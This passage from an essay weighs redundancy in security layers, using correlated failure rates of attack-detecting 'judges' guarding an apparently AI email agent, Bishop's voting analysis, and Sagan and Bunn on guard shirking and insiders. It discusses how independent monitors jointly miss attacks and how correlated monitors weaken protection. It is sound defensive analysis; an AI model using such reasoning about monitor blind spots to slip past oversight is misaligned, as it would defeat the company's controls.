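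Bishop analyzes the choice using the probability that a program has no faults. He makes the worst-case assumption that all faulty programs fail in the same way. Three programs that vote are then safe only if at least two are fault-free, while a pair that takes the safe action whenever either program calls for it needs only one fault-free program. The pair resembles two layers that can each block an attack.

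| Chance that a program has a fault | Chance that a voting group of three is unsafe | Chance that a pair is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 16% | 6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Voting is far better than using a single program when the programs are good, but no better when they are mediocre. Bishop therefore concludes that diversity works best alongside careful quality control and can't replace it. In his figures, he assumes that a fault in one program doesn't make a fault in another more likely, which is optimistic if both teams find the same parts difficult.

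Bishop considers separate versions worthwhile when engineers understand the requirements well and have no fundamentally different system to use as a backup, as in railway signaling. Otherwise, he suggests looking for diversity at a higher level, because two excellent programs could both implement the same wrong requirement.

Instead of having two security engineers each build a layer, a company can have one build a layer and the other review it. Reviewing costs less, but Littlewood and Strigini note that people shown a finished solution sometimes overlook mistakes they probably wouldn't have made themselves.

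### An illustrative budget

Suppose the company has one judge that misses 10% of attacks and enough money for one improvement. It can cut the judge's miss rate to 5% or buy a second judge that also misses 10%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

With two judges, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is their failure correlation. The second judge is the better choice if this rate is below 0.05, which requires φ to be below about 0.44.

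The company may also have to pay for separation out of the same budget. Suppose that after hiring a separate team, it can afford only a second judge that misses 20% of attacks. The joint miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.12φ. The table shows how many of 1,000 attacks get through in each case.

| φ | Improve the first judge | Add a judge that misses 10% | Add a judge that misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
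| 0.2 | 50 | 28 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 64 | 92 |

Paying for separation lowers the break-even correlation from 0.44 to 0.25. Yang's pairs of judges had correlations between 0.15 and 0.60, so a second judge may or may not be the better buy. Pairing pattern rules with a judge gave correlations near zero, which would make the second layer the better buy even at the higher price.

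Separation is worth its cost only if it reduces φ enough. If one team maintained both judges and φ were 0.5, 55 attacks would succeed with a second judge that missed 10%. If a separate team brought φ down to 0.3 but left money only for the weaker judge, 56 would succeed.

The break-even point also depends on how good the first layer is. If the first layer and the new one each miss a share p of attacks, buying the new one beats halving p when

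φ < (½ − p) / (1 − p).

This limit is close to 0.5 for very accurate layers, about 0.29 when each misses 30% of attacks, and zero when each misses half. Halving a miss rate may be cheap for a new layer but very expensive for one the company has already refined. The second layer's false alarms would also count against it.

### When extra protection makes people less careful

The budget example assumes that adding a second judge leaves the first unchanged, but people may behave differently once they know someone else is watching. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised this concern about nuclear facilities, which were adding guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards could mean less security.

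The first is common-mode error, a single fault that disables everything. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's comparison with aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. The equivalent danger among guards is an insider who helps the attackers, and a larger force is more likely to include one.

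For the email agent, the effect of extra staff depends on what each person can do. Suppose each administrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning dishonest in a given year. If one team of five controls both layers, the chance that a dishonest administrator could switch both off is about 1 in 200. With two separate teams of five, it would take a dishonest person on each team, and the chance falls to about 1 in 40,000. But if all ten can read the company's email, the chance that a dishonest administrator is reading it doubles to about 1 in 100.

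Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's model of this. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If e is each guard's effectiveness and n is the number of guards, the force as a whole has an effectiveness of

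1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Bunn finds it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor, such as 0.85 or 0.95. His assumptions lead to very different results.

| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
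| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in every column. The columns differ in what happens later. Bunn says there are no public data on how strong the effect is, and he suggests collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already use to test their guards.

The same reasoning applies to layers. Suppose two teams each run a layer that misses 10% of attacks, and both become careless because the other layer exists. If the layers fail independently, the pair is still better than one carefully run layer until each miss rate reaches about 32%. If their failures are correlated with φ = 0.4, that advantage disappears at about 19%.

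Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, which means that people who feel safer take greater risks. The company might let its agent make payments because the agent now has two layers of defense, and end up in more danger than when the agent had one layer and could only send email.

Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay. It could also require two people for any critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards would do less harm than one among five. But Bunn adds that facilities expanding in a hurry may overwork their guards or check recruits less carefully.

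Other replies disputed how far Sagan's argument goes. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three mechanisms. Common-mode error made security fall after an initial rise, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline alone, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. The simulation assumes that managers' ability to supervise guards stays fixed as the force grows, so each new recruit makes infiltration easier. The paper has no data on whether real facilities behave this way. A company that adds a second team without anyone to oversee both would come closest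 to matching the assumption.

### Cheaper code and the cost of separation

Shape of Code describes a project in which researchers used language models to create 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, work that few organizations would have paid people to do.

AI-written code makes a second layer cheaper to build, but the company still has to pay for separate accounts, people on call, incident investigations and tests of the whole stack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the layer costs $100,000 to build and $80,000 a year to run with its own team, or $500,000 over five years. If AI cuts the building cost by 90%, the total falls to $410,000, a saving of 18%.

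AI agents could take over some of that work too, but if both teams relied on the same model, the company would lose some of the separation it was paying for.
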